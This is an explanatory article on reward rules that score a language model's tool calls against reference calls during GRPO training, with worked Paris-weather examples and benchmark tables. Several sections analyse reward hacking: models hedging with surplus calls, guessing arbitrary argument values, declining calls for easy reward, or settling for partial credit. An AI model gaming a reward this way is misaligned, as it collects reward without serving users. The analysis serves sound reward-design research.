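# Rewarding correct tool names and arguments when training language models to call functions

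## Function calls, reference calls and training by reward

Function calling, also known as tool use, lets a large language model use other software. The model only produces text, so it writes a short structured request, such as one to look up a forecast or issue a refund, and a surrounding program runs the function and passes the result back. Developers teach models this skill partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts an answer, a rule gives the answer a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common rule compares the model's call with a call stored in the training data as the right answer, and gives points for the right tool, argument names and argument values.

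Computing such a reward takes a few lines of code and doesn't require a working weather service or payment system. But the reward measures how closely a call resembles one stored call, while the user wants a forecast or a refund. The main question about these rewards is whether resemblance is a good enough stand-in for usefulness.

### A call and its schema

Suppose that on 6 December 2026 a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Paris, and the model has access to a tool named get_forecast. Along with the request, the model receives a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool:

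```
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Return the weather forecast for one city on one day.",
  "parameters": {
    "city": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city"},
    "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Day, as YYYY-MM-DD"},
    "unit": {"type": "string", "description": "celsius or fahrenheit",
             "default": "celsius"}
  }
}
```

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, reduce every tool to these same parts: a name, a description in ordinary language, and instructions for the inputs. The inputs are the tool's arguments (some papers say "parameters"). Each argument has a name, such as city, and the model has to fill in a value. For the Paris request the right call is:

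```
get_forecast(city="Paris", date="2026-12-07", unit="celsius")
```

Some arguments are harder to fill in than others. The model can copy "Paris" from the request. It has to work out the date by knowing what day it is, adding one, and writing the result in the schema's format. The request doesn't mention units, but since unit defaults to celsius, the tool would return the same forecast if the call left that argument out.

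The model usually writes the call as JSON, a text format of labelled fields. A program can then parse the output into a tool name and a dictionary of arguments and values, after which the order of the arguments no longer matters.

Some requests need several calls. In an example from *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024), a user wants the weather in Palo Alto and Paris, and the model should call the weather function twice in a single answer. Researchers call these parallel calls. Other requests need no call. If get_forecast is the only tool available and the user wants a train ticket, the model should decline or reply in words.

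### Where reference calls come from

A reference call is the call that the training data give as the right answer for a particular request and history. People seldom write reference calls by hand, mostly because of the cost. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) paid annotators about $8 per dialogue to write the test set for *API-Bank*, and discarded 21.5% of the first 400 dialogues. For the training set, they used five cooperating copies of ChatGPT, which cut the cost to about 10 cents per dialogue. Annotators checked 100 of the generated samples and judged 94% of them usable.

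The reward experiments repeatedly use the xLAM, ToolACE and Hammer datasets, and models wrote most of their contents too. xLAM's 60,000 examples come from Liu and colleagues' APIGen pipeline. The pipeline gives a model a few tool descriptions and sample questions, and the model generates a user request and the call that answers it. Each pair goes through three checks. First, a program confirms that the call parses and uses only tools and arguments that exist. The pipeline then executes the call. Finally, another language model judges whether the result fits the request.

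Each generator produced about 40,000 pairs, of which these filters kept 84% for the strongest model and 34% for the weakest. The released data come from the best two generators. Putting rejected pairs back into the training set made the trained models worse. The three checks establish that the stored call runs and looks sensible, but they don't test whether other calls would have served the user just as well.

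*ToolACE* (Liu et al., 2025) contains more conversation. Liu et al. generated the dialogues by having several model agents talk to one another, and checked the output with both rules and models. The dataset's 26,507 tools are also synthetic.

In *Hammer*, a reworking of xLAM, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) noticed that models rely on the names of tools and arguments and neglect the descriptions, and that their accuracy falls when a new set of tools follows other naming habits. They therefore masked the names. In a masked copy of the Paris example, get_forecast might become q7_rX and city might become b2k, with the reference call changed to match, so the model could find the right tool only by reading its description. Lin and colleagues also found that small models fine-tuned on xLAM became better at making calls but worse at refraining from them, so they added 7,500 examples in which no tool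 fits and the correct output is an empty list. The decline is not very surprising, since no xLAM example has "no call" as its answer, compared with 56.1% of the examples in ToolACE, according to the counts in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026).

### Cutting a conversation into steps

A matching rule needs one model output and one reference to compare it with, and a long conversation contains many calls. The usual solution is to cut it up. Say the user wants tomorrow's Paris weather emailed to a colleague. The stored conversation then contains a forecast call, the tool's reply (rain, 6 degrees) and an email call, and it yields two separate training examples:

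- Given the request, produce the get_forecast call.
- Given the request, the reference get_forecast call and the stored reply, produce the email call.

Zhang and colleagues treated the multi-turn part of ToolACE this way, and 800 conversations became 1,470 single-step examples after cleaning. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) did the same with its 4,000 training examples, of which 2,000 came from ToolACE and 1,000 each from xLAM and the masked Hammer data.

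The second example always uses the reference history, so even a model that asked for the wrong date in the first example starts the second with the correct forecast. It never has to continue from its own mistakes or repair them. Qian and colleagues justify this by arguing that the data supply a correct call at every step, so doing well at each step should lead to doing well on the whole task. That seems right as long as the model's calls stay close to those in the data, but once they diverge, the model faces a situation that these single-step examples did not cover.

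### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a request with its reference answer and adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write exactly that answer, token by token. A call with the same arguments in a different order counts as a deviation.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a reward grades them. Most of the work on matching rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It goes as follows:

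1. Take one training example and let the model write a group of N answers to it, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Qian and colleagues sampled four answers per example, Laskar and colleagues eight.
2. Score each answer, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_N.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
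5. Adjust the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the advantage formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Suppose the model generates a group of four answers to the Paris request, and the reward is 1 for a call equal to the reference and 0 for anything else. One answer matches the reference, one has the date wrong by a day, one calls a different tool, and one is a conversational reply with no call. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the other three get about −0.58 each. The call with the wrong date is therefore penalized as much as the reply with no call, and only a reward with partial credit could separate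 them.

If all four answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the example teaches the model nothing, whether the answers were all perfect or all hopeless. (The denominator is zero as well in that case, which is why Qian and colleagues add a small constant to it.)

The advantage applies to the whole answer, including any reasoning the model wrote before the call. Reasoning that tends to lead to a high-scoring call therefore becomes more common, even though the reward depends only on the call and the layout. This means the training data do not need to include example reasoning for the model to copy.

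Two further parts of the method limit how fast the model changes. GRPO compares an answer's probability before and after an update, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio passes a set limit. Many versions also subtract a penalty when the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself. Laskar and colleagues keep a small penalty. Qian and colleagues drop it so that the model can adapt more freely to the new output format, and they report faster convergence with comparable results.

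### What a reward can look at

GRPO uses a number to score each answer, and that number can come from any source. The simplest is a format reward, which gives points for putting the reasoning and the call inside the required tags and in the required order. A request for the weather in Lima would earn the full format reward if it followed this layout.

Fixed rules compute a matching reward from the similarity between the model's call and the reference call, without running any tool during training. Zhang and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both combine a matching reward with a format check, but Zhang and colleagues give credit only for a complete match, while Qian and colleagues also give it for a partial one. When the reference is to make no call, Laskar and colleagues give the full reward if the model makes none and no reward if it makes one.

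Other rewards take more setup. One option is to execute the call and check whether it works; get_forecast, for instance, would probably return an error for date="tomorrow". A final-state reward compares the database or environment after the calls with its expected state. This works for a refund, which changes an account, but not for a forecast lookup, which changes nothing. An outcome reward depends only on whether the task ended in the right answer. The model can therefore get the Paris forecast with any tool and any sequence of calls, though Qian and colleagues consider this signal too coarse to teach a model how to choose tools and fill in arguments.

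### BFCL and API-Bank

Researchers mostly report the effects of these rewards on two benchmarks. The better known is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes as the de facto standard. Much of it uses syntax-tree matching, in which a program parses the model's call and checks, among other things, the function name, required arguments and data types. Reordered arguments and small formatting differences pass (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026), but a value of the wrong type fails. For other items, the benchmark runs the call and checks the result.

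Result tables split BFCL into several columns. "Non-live" items are synthetic tasks curated by experts, while "live" items come from real user interactions and are often more ambiguous. The third version (V3), which many of the reward papers use, has 3,951 single-turn tests and 1,000 multi-turn tests, according to *LoopTool* (2025). The multi-turn tests check the state of the backend system after each turn, so they come much closer to measuring whether the calls achieved anything.

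The irrelevance detection part of BFCL tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when no tool fits. A high score is meaningful only if the model is also accurate on items that do need a call. The smallest Qwen2.5 model that Qian and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 82.49% on irrelevance detection before any training, but got only 16% of the non-live syntax-tree items right. It presumably passed the irrelevance tests largely because it so rarely produced a usable call.

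Overall BFCL scores are not comparable across versions. According to *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation library, agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the total score in the fourth version, and multi-turn tasks make up 30%. Live and non-live calls, the tasks best suited to matching rewards, are down to 10% each.

API-Bank is older and smaller, with 73 working tools, 314 dialogues and 753 annotated calls. It has three levels. At the first, the model sees descriptions of the tools it may need. At the second, it has to find the right tool with a search function before calling it, and at the third, it must also plan a chain of several calls. The second and third levels have only 50 dialogues each, so small differences in score there deserve little weight.

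Li and colleagues reset the databases and then count the model's call as correct if it performs the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same result. In one item, which *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) uses as an illustration, the reference call is Calculator(formula='(5+6)*3'). A model that wrote '3*(5+6)' would also get 33 and pass, although a literal comparison of the two formulas would fail it. Some papers report API-Bank results using other measures. Lin and colleagues, for example, give F1 scores (a measure that combines missed items and wrong extras) for function names alone and for names with arguments.

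## How a call is scored against the reference

A matching reward compares only the model's call and the reference call, and turns their differences into a number. Unlike API-Bank's test, it never runs the call. The details of the rule therefore determine which mistakes lower the reward a lot and which barely change it. This section starts with the rule that Qian and colleagues published in April 2025, because several later papers copy or adapt it.

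### Tool names, argument names and values

Let G be the reference calls for one training example and P the calls the model wrote. Either can contain several calls, since some requests need parallel ones. Qian and colleagues add three scores.

The first score concerns tool names:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

N_G is the set of tool names in the reference calls, N_P is the set in the model's calls, and vertical bars denote the size of a set. The fraction is the number of names in both sets divided by the number in at least one (intersection over union, or Jaccard similarity). It equals 1 if the sets are the same, 0 if they share no names, and 1/2 if the model names the right tool and one unnecessary tool.

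For the other two scores, each reference call G_j needs a partner P_i among the model's calls. The second score measures the overlap of argument names within each pair:

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{G_j \in G} \frac{|\operatorname{keys}(G_j) \cap \operatorname{keys}(P_i)|}{|\operatorname{keys}(G_j) \cup \operatorname{keys}(P_i)|}$$

Here keys(G_j) is the set of argument names in the reference call. For the Paris request, these are city, date and unit. Each reference call contributes at most 1 point, however many arguments it has.

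The third score counts equal values:

$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{G_j \in G} \; \sum_{k \in \operatorname{keys}(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_i[k]\big]$$

G_j[k] is the reference call's value for argument k, and 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is a plain count, so a reference call with three arguments contributes up to 3 points.

The rule pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total, R_max. Suppose the user wants tomorrow's weather in Palo Alto and Paris, and the model makes the two correct calls in the opposite order from the reference. Pairing them by position would mismatch the city twice, but the best pairing has no errors.

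Finally, the rule divides R_max by the highest total possible for that example and stretches the result to run from −3 to 3:

$$S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_{G_j \in G} |\operatorname{keys}(G_j)| \qquad\qquad R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

The three terms of S_max are the maximum scores for tool names, argument names and argument values. The total reward also includes a format reward of 0 or 1, so its maximum is 4.

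### The Paris call, scored

The reference is get_forecast(city="Paris", date="2026-12-07", unit="celsius"), one call with three arguments, so S_max is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The printed formula gives these scores:

| Model's call | Tool name | Argument names | Values | Total out of 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| get_forecast with city="London" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
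| get_forecast with unit left out | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 3.67 | 1.4 |
| Another tool with the same three arguments | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.8 |
| get_weekly_forecast(city="Paris") | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.33 | −1.4 |

The model loses one of the five points for a wrong value. It loses more for a missing argument, because it misses the point for the value and part of the point for argument names. Writing location="Paris" instead of city="Paris" lowers the score further, to 1.2, because the two calls then share only two of the four argument names used between them. An invented fourth argument, such as language="en", lowers the score only slightly, to 2.7, if the rest is right.

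Values earn no partial credit of their own. A date that is one day off loses as much as date="banana".

A single wrong value lowers the score less when the reference has more arguments. For one reference call with k arguments, it removes 6/(2 + k) points on the final scale, which is 2 points for a call with one argument, 1.2 for the Paris call and 0.5 for a call with ten.

### Does the tool name have to be right first?

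In the fourth row of the table, a call to the wrong tool still earns 1.8 because its arguments have the right names and values. Qian and colleagues don't say whether the rule compares arguments only between calls that name the same tool. If it does, the call to the wrong tool has no matching call in the reference, and both calls at the bottom of the table drop to −3.

Their released code would settle the question, but the paper's text fits either reading. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence for the stricter one. Its authors trained models with this reward, and their restatement gives the score for argument names "on the premise that the tool name is correct". A reference call with no matching prediction is paired with an empty one. Because they had worked with the reward, they may well have been describing what the code does. However, they print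 the value score as a fraction instead of a count, so their restatement isn't an exact copy. The figures of 1.8 and −1.4 hold for the printed formula, but it is doubtful whether they apply to any actual training run.

### The formula in late 2026

Gao, Luo and colleagues (October 2026) use almost the same formula in *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints*, and they train on the same 4,000 examples as Qian and colleagues. They also use the score to decide when a larger model should guide training. A small model (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) learns from its own attempts through GRPO, and when an attempt scores below a threshold, the larger model rates it token by token and those ratings adjust the training signal.

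The threshold that worked best was 3.99 out of 4. A single wrong value in the Paris call lowers the total to 2.8, so in practice any attempt that differs from the reference or breaks the format scores below 3.99. The share of such attempts fell from 84.1% to 55.7% over the training run that Gao and colleagues plot.

Lower thresholds leave near misses uncorrected. With a threshold of 3.0, the smallest model's overall score on the fourth version of BFCL fell from 18.99 to 6.19. A good part of that drop may be noise, since the same model scored 10.78 with no such ratings and each setting had only one training run.

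### Three other ways to divide the points

Other papers keep the same ingredients and combine them differently.

Laskar and colleagues use fixed weights of 0.2 for output that parses, 0.3 for tool names and 0.5 for arguments. Their rule pairs calls by tool name, so a call to the wrong tool gets no credit for its arguments. The argument score is the fraction of reference arguments with the right value in each pair, averaged over the pairs. The rule doesn't score argument names separately. Each surplus argument cuts the pair's fraction by a quarter of its value, and each surplus call takes 0.1 off the total.

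*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without a stored dataset. One copy of the model writes requests and their reference calls, and a second copy learns to answer them. The second copy earns 0.2 for the correct tool name, up to 0.3 for argument names and up to 0.5 for argument values. The score for names is based on F1, which is twice the number of shared names divided by the total number of names in the two calls. The score for values is based on the fraction of arguments present in both calls whose values are equal. The rule averages the scores over the reference calls and divides the average by 1 + 0.25 × the number of extra calls. As printed, the rule scores the arguments even if the tool name is wrong.

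In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on small language models (SLMs), Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) give 0.125 points for valid JSON, 0.375 for correct tool names and 0.5 for correct arguments. Arguments count only if the tool name is right. When the model makes too many calls, the points for names and arguments are multiplied by the ratio of expected to actual calls. Any text outside the JSON reduces the whole reward to zero.

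The next table applies the four printed rules to the Paris request. The first column of scores runs from −3 to 3 and the others from 0 to 1. The scores from Laskar et al. and Paprunia et al. include points for parsing.

| Model's answer | Qian and colleagues | Laskar and colleagues | Acikgoz and colleagues | Paprunia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
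| city="London" | 1.8 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| unit left out | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| get_forecast(city="Paris") | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Surplus argument language="en" | 2.7 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Right call, then one for 8 December | 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Another tool, same three arguments | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| get_weekly_forecast(city="Paris") | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

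All three fixed-weight rules give more points for arguments than for tool names. Laskar et al. and Paprunia et al. give arguments a weight of 0.5, and Acikgoz et al. give them 0.8 (argument names and values combined). Paprunia et al. chose their weights by observing what models found difficult. They cut the weight for valid JSON from 0.5 to 0.125 because models learned it quickly. Tool names then proved more stable than arguments, in which models kept inventing small details. Feng et al. similarly found that a model that gets the tool name right usually gets the argument names right too, but that values are much harder. In the error analysis by Acikgoz et al., wrong values and missing arguments were the main remaining problem after training.

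Fixed weights also give the tool name the same share of the total score in every example. In Qian and colleagues' formula, that share shrinks as the number of arguments grows, from one fifth for the Paris call to one twelfth for a call with ten arguments.

### Guessing a value or leaving it out

Suppose a model gets the city and unit right but often gets the date wrong. It can write a date anyway or leave the argument out, and the four rules reward different choices.

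The formula from Qian et al. gives a call 1.8 if the date is wrong and 1.4 if it is missing, so guessing a date always scores higher than leaving it out. Laskar et al. and Paprunia et al. give 0.83 in both cases, so a guess scores higher only if it is correct.

Acikgoz and colleagues' rule, by contrast, penalizes a wrong value more than a missing argument. It compares values only for arguments that both calls contain, so a missing date lowers the reward by just 0.06, through the F1 score, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.17. A model whose dates are right less than 64% of the time gets a higher average reward by leaving the date out. Even get_forecast(city="Paris"), with no other arguments, gets a slightly higher reward than a full call with one wrong value.

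Whether it is better to omit an argument or guess it depends on the tool. If a weather tool requires a date, omitting it produces an error message that the model can read and act on, while guessing can produce a forecast for the wrong day without anyone noticing. For a refund, an error message is clearly better than a guessed amount.

Paprunia and colleagues report this kind of guessing in early experiments, where they used mild penalties for wrong arguments and the models filled in arbitrary values when uncertain. Their final rule, which they present as a stricter replacement, still gives partial credit for arguments and adds no extra penalty for a wrong guess, so it's not obvious why the guessing should have stopped.

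Most of the rules barely penalize surplus arguments, and Paprunia and colleagues' rule doesn't penalize them at all, because it only counts how many of the expected arguments are correct. Laskar and colleagues' rule is the strictest, and four surplus arguments in a call remove all of its argument points. A rule that uses only the reference can't distinguish an argument that the tool doesn't accept from a harmless optional one. If the reference call omitted `unit`, a model that wrote `unit="celsius"` would receive the penalty for a surplus argument.

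### Surplus and missing calls

A model can also hedge by making extra calls. If it gets the date wrong half the time, it can request the forecast for both 7 and 8 December, and one of the two calls will match the reference.

The printed formula of Qian and colleagues doesn't discourage this at all. N_G and N_P are sets, so a second call to get_forecast adds no new name, and the other two scores run only over the reference calls. The hedged answer gets the full 3 points. A single guess that is right half of the time averages 2.4. (A program that counted repeated names would charge for the second call, so this may be another place where the code and the formula differ.)

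Paprunia and colleagues found that when surplus calls carried only a soft penalty, models added calls to hedge, as expected from the arithmetic, since a redundant call still earned a little reward. They give no figures for how often this happened, and they tested only models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters trained for 500 steps.

With two possible dates, all three of the other rules penalize a hedged answer enough that it scores lower than a single guess does on average. Under Laskar and colleagues' rule, the hedged answer scores 0.9 if the rule pairs the right call with the reference, while a single guess averages about 0.92.

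Uncertainty about which tool to call affects the score much more. Suppose a model picks get_forecast half the time and get_weekly_forecast the other half, with the same three arguments. Under Laskar and colleagues' rule, a single guess averages 0.6 and calling both tools earns 0.9, so the 0.1 deduction is far too small to discourage hedging. Under Paprunia and colleagues' rule, both strategies score 0.56. Acikgoz and colleagues' rule favors the single guess, but only because it gives 0.8 for the wrong tool.

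None of these penalties depends on what the extra call does. A fixed deduction is the same for an unnecessary forecast lookup, which wastes a moment, and an unnecessary refund, which costs money.

Missing calls raise the opposite problem. Suppose the model answers the earlier request for Palo Alto and Paris with only the Paris call, and gets it right. Acikgoz and colleagues' rule gives 0.5, since it averages over both reference calls. Paprunia and colleagues' gives 0.56, and Qian and colleagues' gives 0.33 on a scale that goes up to 3. But Laskar and colleagues average the argument score only over calls matched to a reference call, so the answer loses only half of the 0.3 for names and scores 0.85. Under that rule, adding the second call improves the score only if at least 40% of its arguments are right.

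When several calls go to the same tool, the score also depends on how they are paired. Acikgoz and colleagues go through the reference calls in order and match each one with the best model call that is still free, which may miss the best overall pairing. Suppose the user wants the Paris forecast for 7 and 8 December, and the model gets the second call right but asks for London on the 9th in place of the first. The rule pairs the reference call for the 7th with the model's call for the 8th, because they share the city and unit. That leaves only the London call to pair with the reference call for the 8th. The answer scores 0.75, while the best pairing would give 0.83.

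Laskar and colleagues pair calls by tool name but don't explain how they choose among several calls with the same name. If they take the first one available, a model that lists Paris before Palo Alto would lose a third of its argument points even though both calls are correct.

### When the right answer is no call

get_forecast can't serve the train-ticket request, so the reference contains no call to compare against. Each rule needs a special case for this, but some lack one.

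When the reference contains no call, any call the model makes earns the minimum of −3 under Qian and colleagues' formula, because the tool name score is 0 and S_max is 1. If the model correctly makes no call, both sets of names are empty and the formula divides zero by zero. It also does this for argument names when a tool takes no arguments and the model correctly supplies none. Any working program must have an extra rule for these cases, which the paper leaves out. They aren't rare, since half of the training examples come from ToolACE, and in more than half of ToolACE the right answer is no call. The format reward may partly handle them, since it checks that the output has the parts that the reference answer has.

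Laskar and colleagues state two special cases. Examples that need no call get an all-or-nothing reward. For tools without arguments, the argument score is 1 if the model supplies none and 0.5 if it adds some.

When no call is correct, the no-call rule gives a reward of 1 to any response without a call, whether it is a helpful question about the train ticket or nonsense. The rule also makes declining to call an easy source of reward in some datasets. No call is correct in 73.3% of the examples that Laskar and colleagues took from Glaive-FC-v2, a collection that mixes ordinary conversation with function calls, so a model that never called a function would average 0.73 there.

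GRPO training on Glaive raised exact-match accuracy on xLAM, where every example needs at least one call, by 1 to 5 points at all six model sizes. These results give no sign that training on Glaive makes models call too little. Training on ToolACE, which has fewer no-call examples, lowered xLAM accuracy at three of the six sizes, in one case from 76.6% to 41.4%. Laskar and colleagues don't explain the drop, and the share of no-call examples doesn't seem to account for it.

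Neither of the other two rules rewards the model for correctly making no call. Acikgoz and colleagues' generator always produces one or two reference calls, so the model never sees a request that it should decline, and their format reward gives points for writing at least one call. Under Paprunia and colleagues' rule, an unnecessary call in valid JSON would earn 0.125, while an empty prediction earns nothing. They trained only on xLAM, which has no requests where the model should make no call. Their results, such as the rise from 6.1% to 71.1% accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 xLAM test requests, therefore don't measure whether the model can refrain from calling.

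### When two values count as equal

The value score depends on an equality test, which rejects many harmless differences if it is strict. If the reference has 5 and the model writes "5", or the reference has "Paris" and the model writes "paris", a character-by-character comparison finds a mismatch. Gao and colleagues state that they use exact matching for values, and the equals sign in Qian and colleagues' formula suggests that they do too.

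The alternative is to normalize both values, converting them to a common form before comparing them. Laskar and colleagues turn strings of digits into numbers and ignore letter case. Acikgoz and colleagues also convert numbers, and they ignore differences in spacing. Both rules would accept "5" for 5, but only Laskar and colleagues' rule would certainly accept "paris" for "Paris".

Normalization keeps the reward from penalizing differences that often don't matter, but it also means the model isn't trained to get them right. If the comparison treats "5" and 5 as equal, the model earns the same reward for either. A tool that expects an integer may reject "5", and BFCL marks a value of the wrong type as an error.

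Some strings of digits are identifiers, and comparing them as numbers can wrongly match different values. The order codes "00417" and "417" are equal as numbers, and two very long account numbers can become equal through rounding. Acikgoz and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by treating long strings of digits as identifiers and comparing them as text. Ignoring letter case can also produce wrong matches. Paprunia and colleagues print a sample xLAM request in which the reference value for an argument named password is "Secure123", and a comparison that ignores case would give full credit for "secure123".

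Laskar and colleagues use the same scoring code for the training reward and for their own test results. The advantage is that the model trains on exactly what they measure. But if the comparison is too lenient somewhere, the test will be lenient in the same place, and the mistake won't show up in the scores.

Acikgoz and colleagues extend the tolerance from values to the layout of the call. Their parser accepts single quotation marks where JSON requires double ones, calls wrapped in a code block, and several common ways of nesting the tool name. It gives zero for placeholders such as "...", which a lenient parser might otherwise accept as values. The tolerance helps a weak model earn some reward early in training, before it has learned the syntax. The program that uses the trained model needs to be equally lenient, or some of the calls that earned full reward will fail to parse.

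## Partial credit, all-or-nothing credit and credit that depends on the right tool

The four rules compared above all give points to a call that is only partly right. Other designs give points only if the whole call is right, or give points for arguments only if the tool name is right. Several teams have compared these designs directly. Partial credit did better in some experiments and all-or-nothing credit in others, sometimes with the same base model.

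### One group of answers, scored three ways

Zhang and colleagues use the strictest design. Their reward is 1 if the reasoning and the call are inside the required tags and the call exactly matches the reference in tool name, argument names and argument values. Any other answer gets 0.

Training can also use an all-or-nothing score for the call alongside separate scores for other properties. NVIDIA's *multi reward verification*, a documentation page for a training toolkit, describes a score of 0 or 1 for matching the expected tool name and arguments, and a separate score for validity against the schema.

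A gated reward gives partial credit, but in a fixed order. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, compare a reference call g with a model's call p as follows:

$$s(g, p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the tool names differ} \\ 0.4 & \text{if only the tool names are equal} \\ 0.7 & \text{if the argument names are equal too} \\ 1 & \text{if the values are equal as well} \end{cases}$$

Each level is all-or-nothing. The model's call must have exactly the same argument names as the reference call to reach 0.7, and getting two of three values right earns no more than getting none right. If there are several reference calls, the rule pairs each with the model's best unused call to the same tool and averages the scores. The reward also includes a small format term.

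Suppose the model's group of answers is the five Paris calls from the previous section. The table gives each call's score and, in brackets, its advantage within the group. The last column uses the formula as printed by Qian and colleagues.

| Model's call | All-or-nothing | Gated | Partial credit (printed formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 (+2.00) | 1 (+1.48) | 3 (+1.15) |
| city="London" | 0 (−0.50) | 0.7 (+0.71) | 1.8 (+0.33) |
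| unit left out | 0 (−0.50) | 0.4 (−0.05) | 1.4 (+0.05) |
| Another tool, same three arguments | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−1.07) | 1.8 (+0.33) |
| get_weekly_forecast(city="Paris") | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−1.07) | −1.4 (−1.86) |

The all-or-nothing reward gives all four imperfect calls the same negative advantage, so training makes them less likely. The gated reward makes the London call more likely and both calls to wrong tools less likely. Under the printed partial-credit formula, a call to the wrong tool gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely even though the group contains a perfect call.

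### When every answer fails

The main argument for partial credit is that the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer scores 0, because all the advantages are also 0. With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens often to a weak model. If each answer has a probability p of being completely right, all N answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 5% and groups of four, that is 81% of the time. Groups of eight reduce it to 66%, but the model has to generate twice as many answers.

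Partial credit can still rank the failures. Without the perfect call, the gated scores in the table above are 0.7, 0.4, 0 and 0. Their advantages are about +1.44, +0.42, −0.93 and −0.93, so training moves the model toward calls with the right tool and the right argument names, which are close to fully correct. Qian and colleagues make this argument when they warn that strict rewards give a sparse signal.

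How much partial credit helps depends on how rarely the model gets a call completely right. Qian and colleagues train for 15 passes through the data with four answers each time, so the model makes 60 attempts at every example. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the model finds the right call at least once in 95% of cases, and a lone success in a group of four gets an advantage of +1.73. An all-or-nothing reward therefore works on such an example, though slowly. If the chance is 0.1%, 60 attempts produce a success only 6% of the time, and partial credit could make a real difference.

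Partial credit also makes less difference once the model is fairly good. For a group of three perfect calls and the London call, the all-or-nothing scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the gated scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.7. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both sets give the same advantages, +0.58 for the perfect calls and −1.73 for the London call. The two designs affect training differently only when a group contains wrong answers with different scores. This should happen less often as the model improves, so partial credit should help weak models most.

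### Settling for the easy points

The same group of four failures also illustrates the argument against partial credit. The London call got an advantage of +1.44, so training made a wrong call more likely. This is fine if the model later finds the right city. If it never does, all its answers to that example may become well-formed calls with the wrong city. They then all score 0.7 and every advantage is 0, so partial credit has only moved the point at which the model stops learning from that example.

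Zhang and colleagues think a model trained with partial credit may overfit to superficial cues, such as the format or a partial match. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learns to collect reward without learning the task.

A perfect call still scores highest under all three designs, so a model that knows the right call has no reason to write another one. When the model is unsure, though, its best choice can depend on the design. Suppose a request has a 60% chance of needing a call, and that when a call is needed, the model gets it completely right 30% of the time and otherwise gets only the values wrong. Calling then earns 0.18 on average under the all-or-nothing reward and 0.47 under the gated one. If correctly declining earns 1, declining averages 0.4 under both, so the model scores higher by declining under the all-or-nothing reward and by calling under the gated one.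 By this reasoning, partial credit should make models call tools too often.

### Coarser rewards on small models

Qian and colleagues tested the question by making their reward coarser in three steps, on three models:

- **Original:** points for the overlap of tool names, the overlap of argument names, and each correct value.
- **Exact names:** the tool names must all match to earn their point, and so must the argument names of each call. Values still count one by one.
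- **Exact arguments:** the argument names and values of a call earn credit only if all of them are right. The tool names still count separately.
- **Exact answer:** the whole set of calls must equal the reference.

All four keep a separate format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives percentages on BFCL v3. "Non-live calls" is the syntax-tree score on synthetic items.

| Model and measure | Original | Exact names | Exact arguments | Exact answer |
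|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, overall | 46.20 | 40.71 | 37.65 | 36.72 |
| – non-live calls | 77.96 | 78.00 | 77.94 | 76.44 |
| – irrelevance detection | 56.44 | 24.84 | 12.45 | 12.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, overall | 52.98 | 52.06 | 51.36 | 51.40 |
| – non-live calls | 81.58 | 81.65 | 81.15 | 79.48 |
| – irrelevance detection | 84.85 | 78.14 | 75.74 | 77.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, overall | 44.10 | 39.82 | 38.62 | 35.95 |
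| – non-live calls | 74.38 | 64.71 | 59.83 | 52.00 |
| – irrelevance detection | 62.23 | 56.68 | 55.68 | 61.92 |

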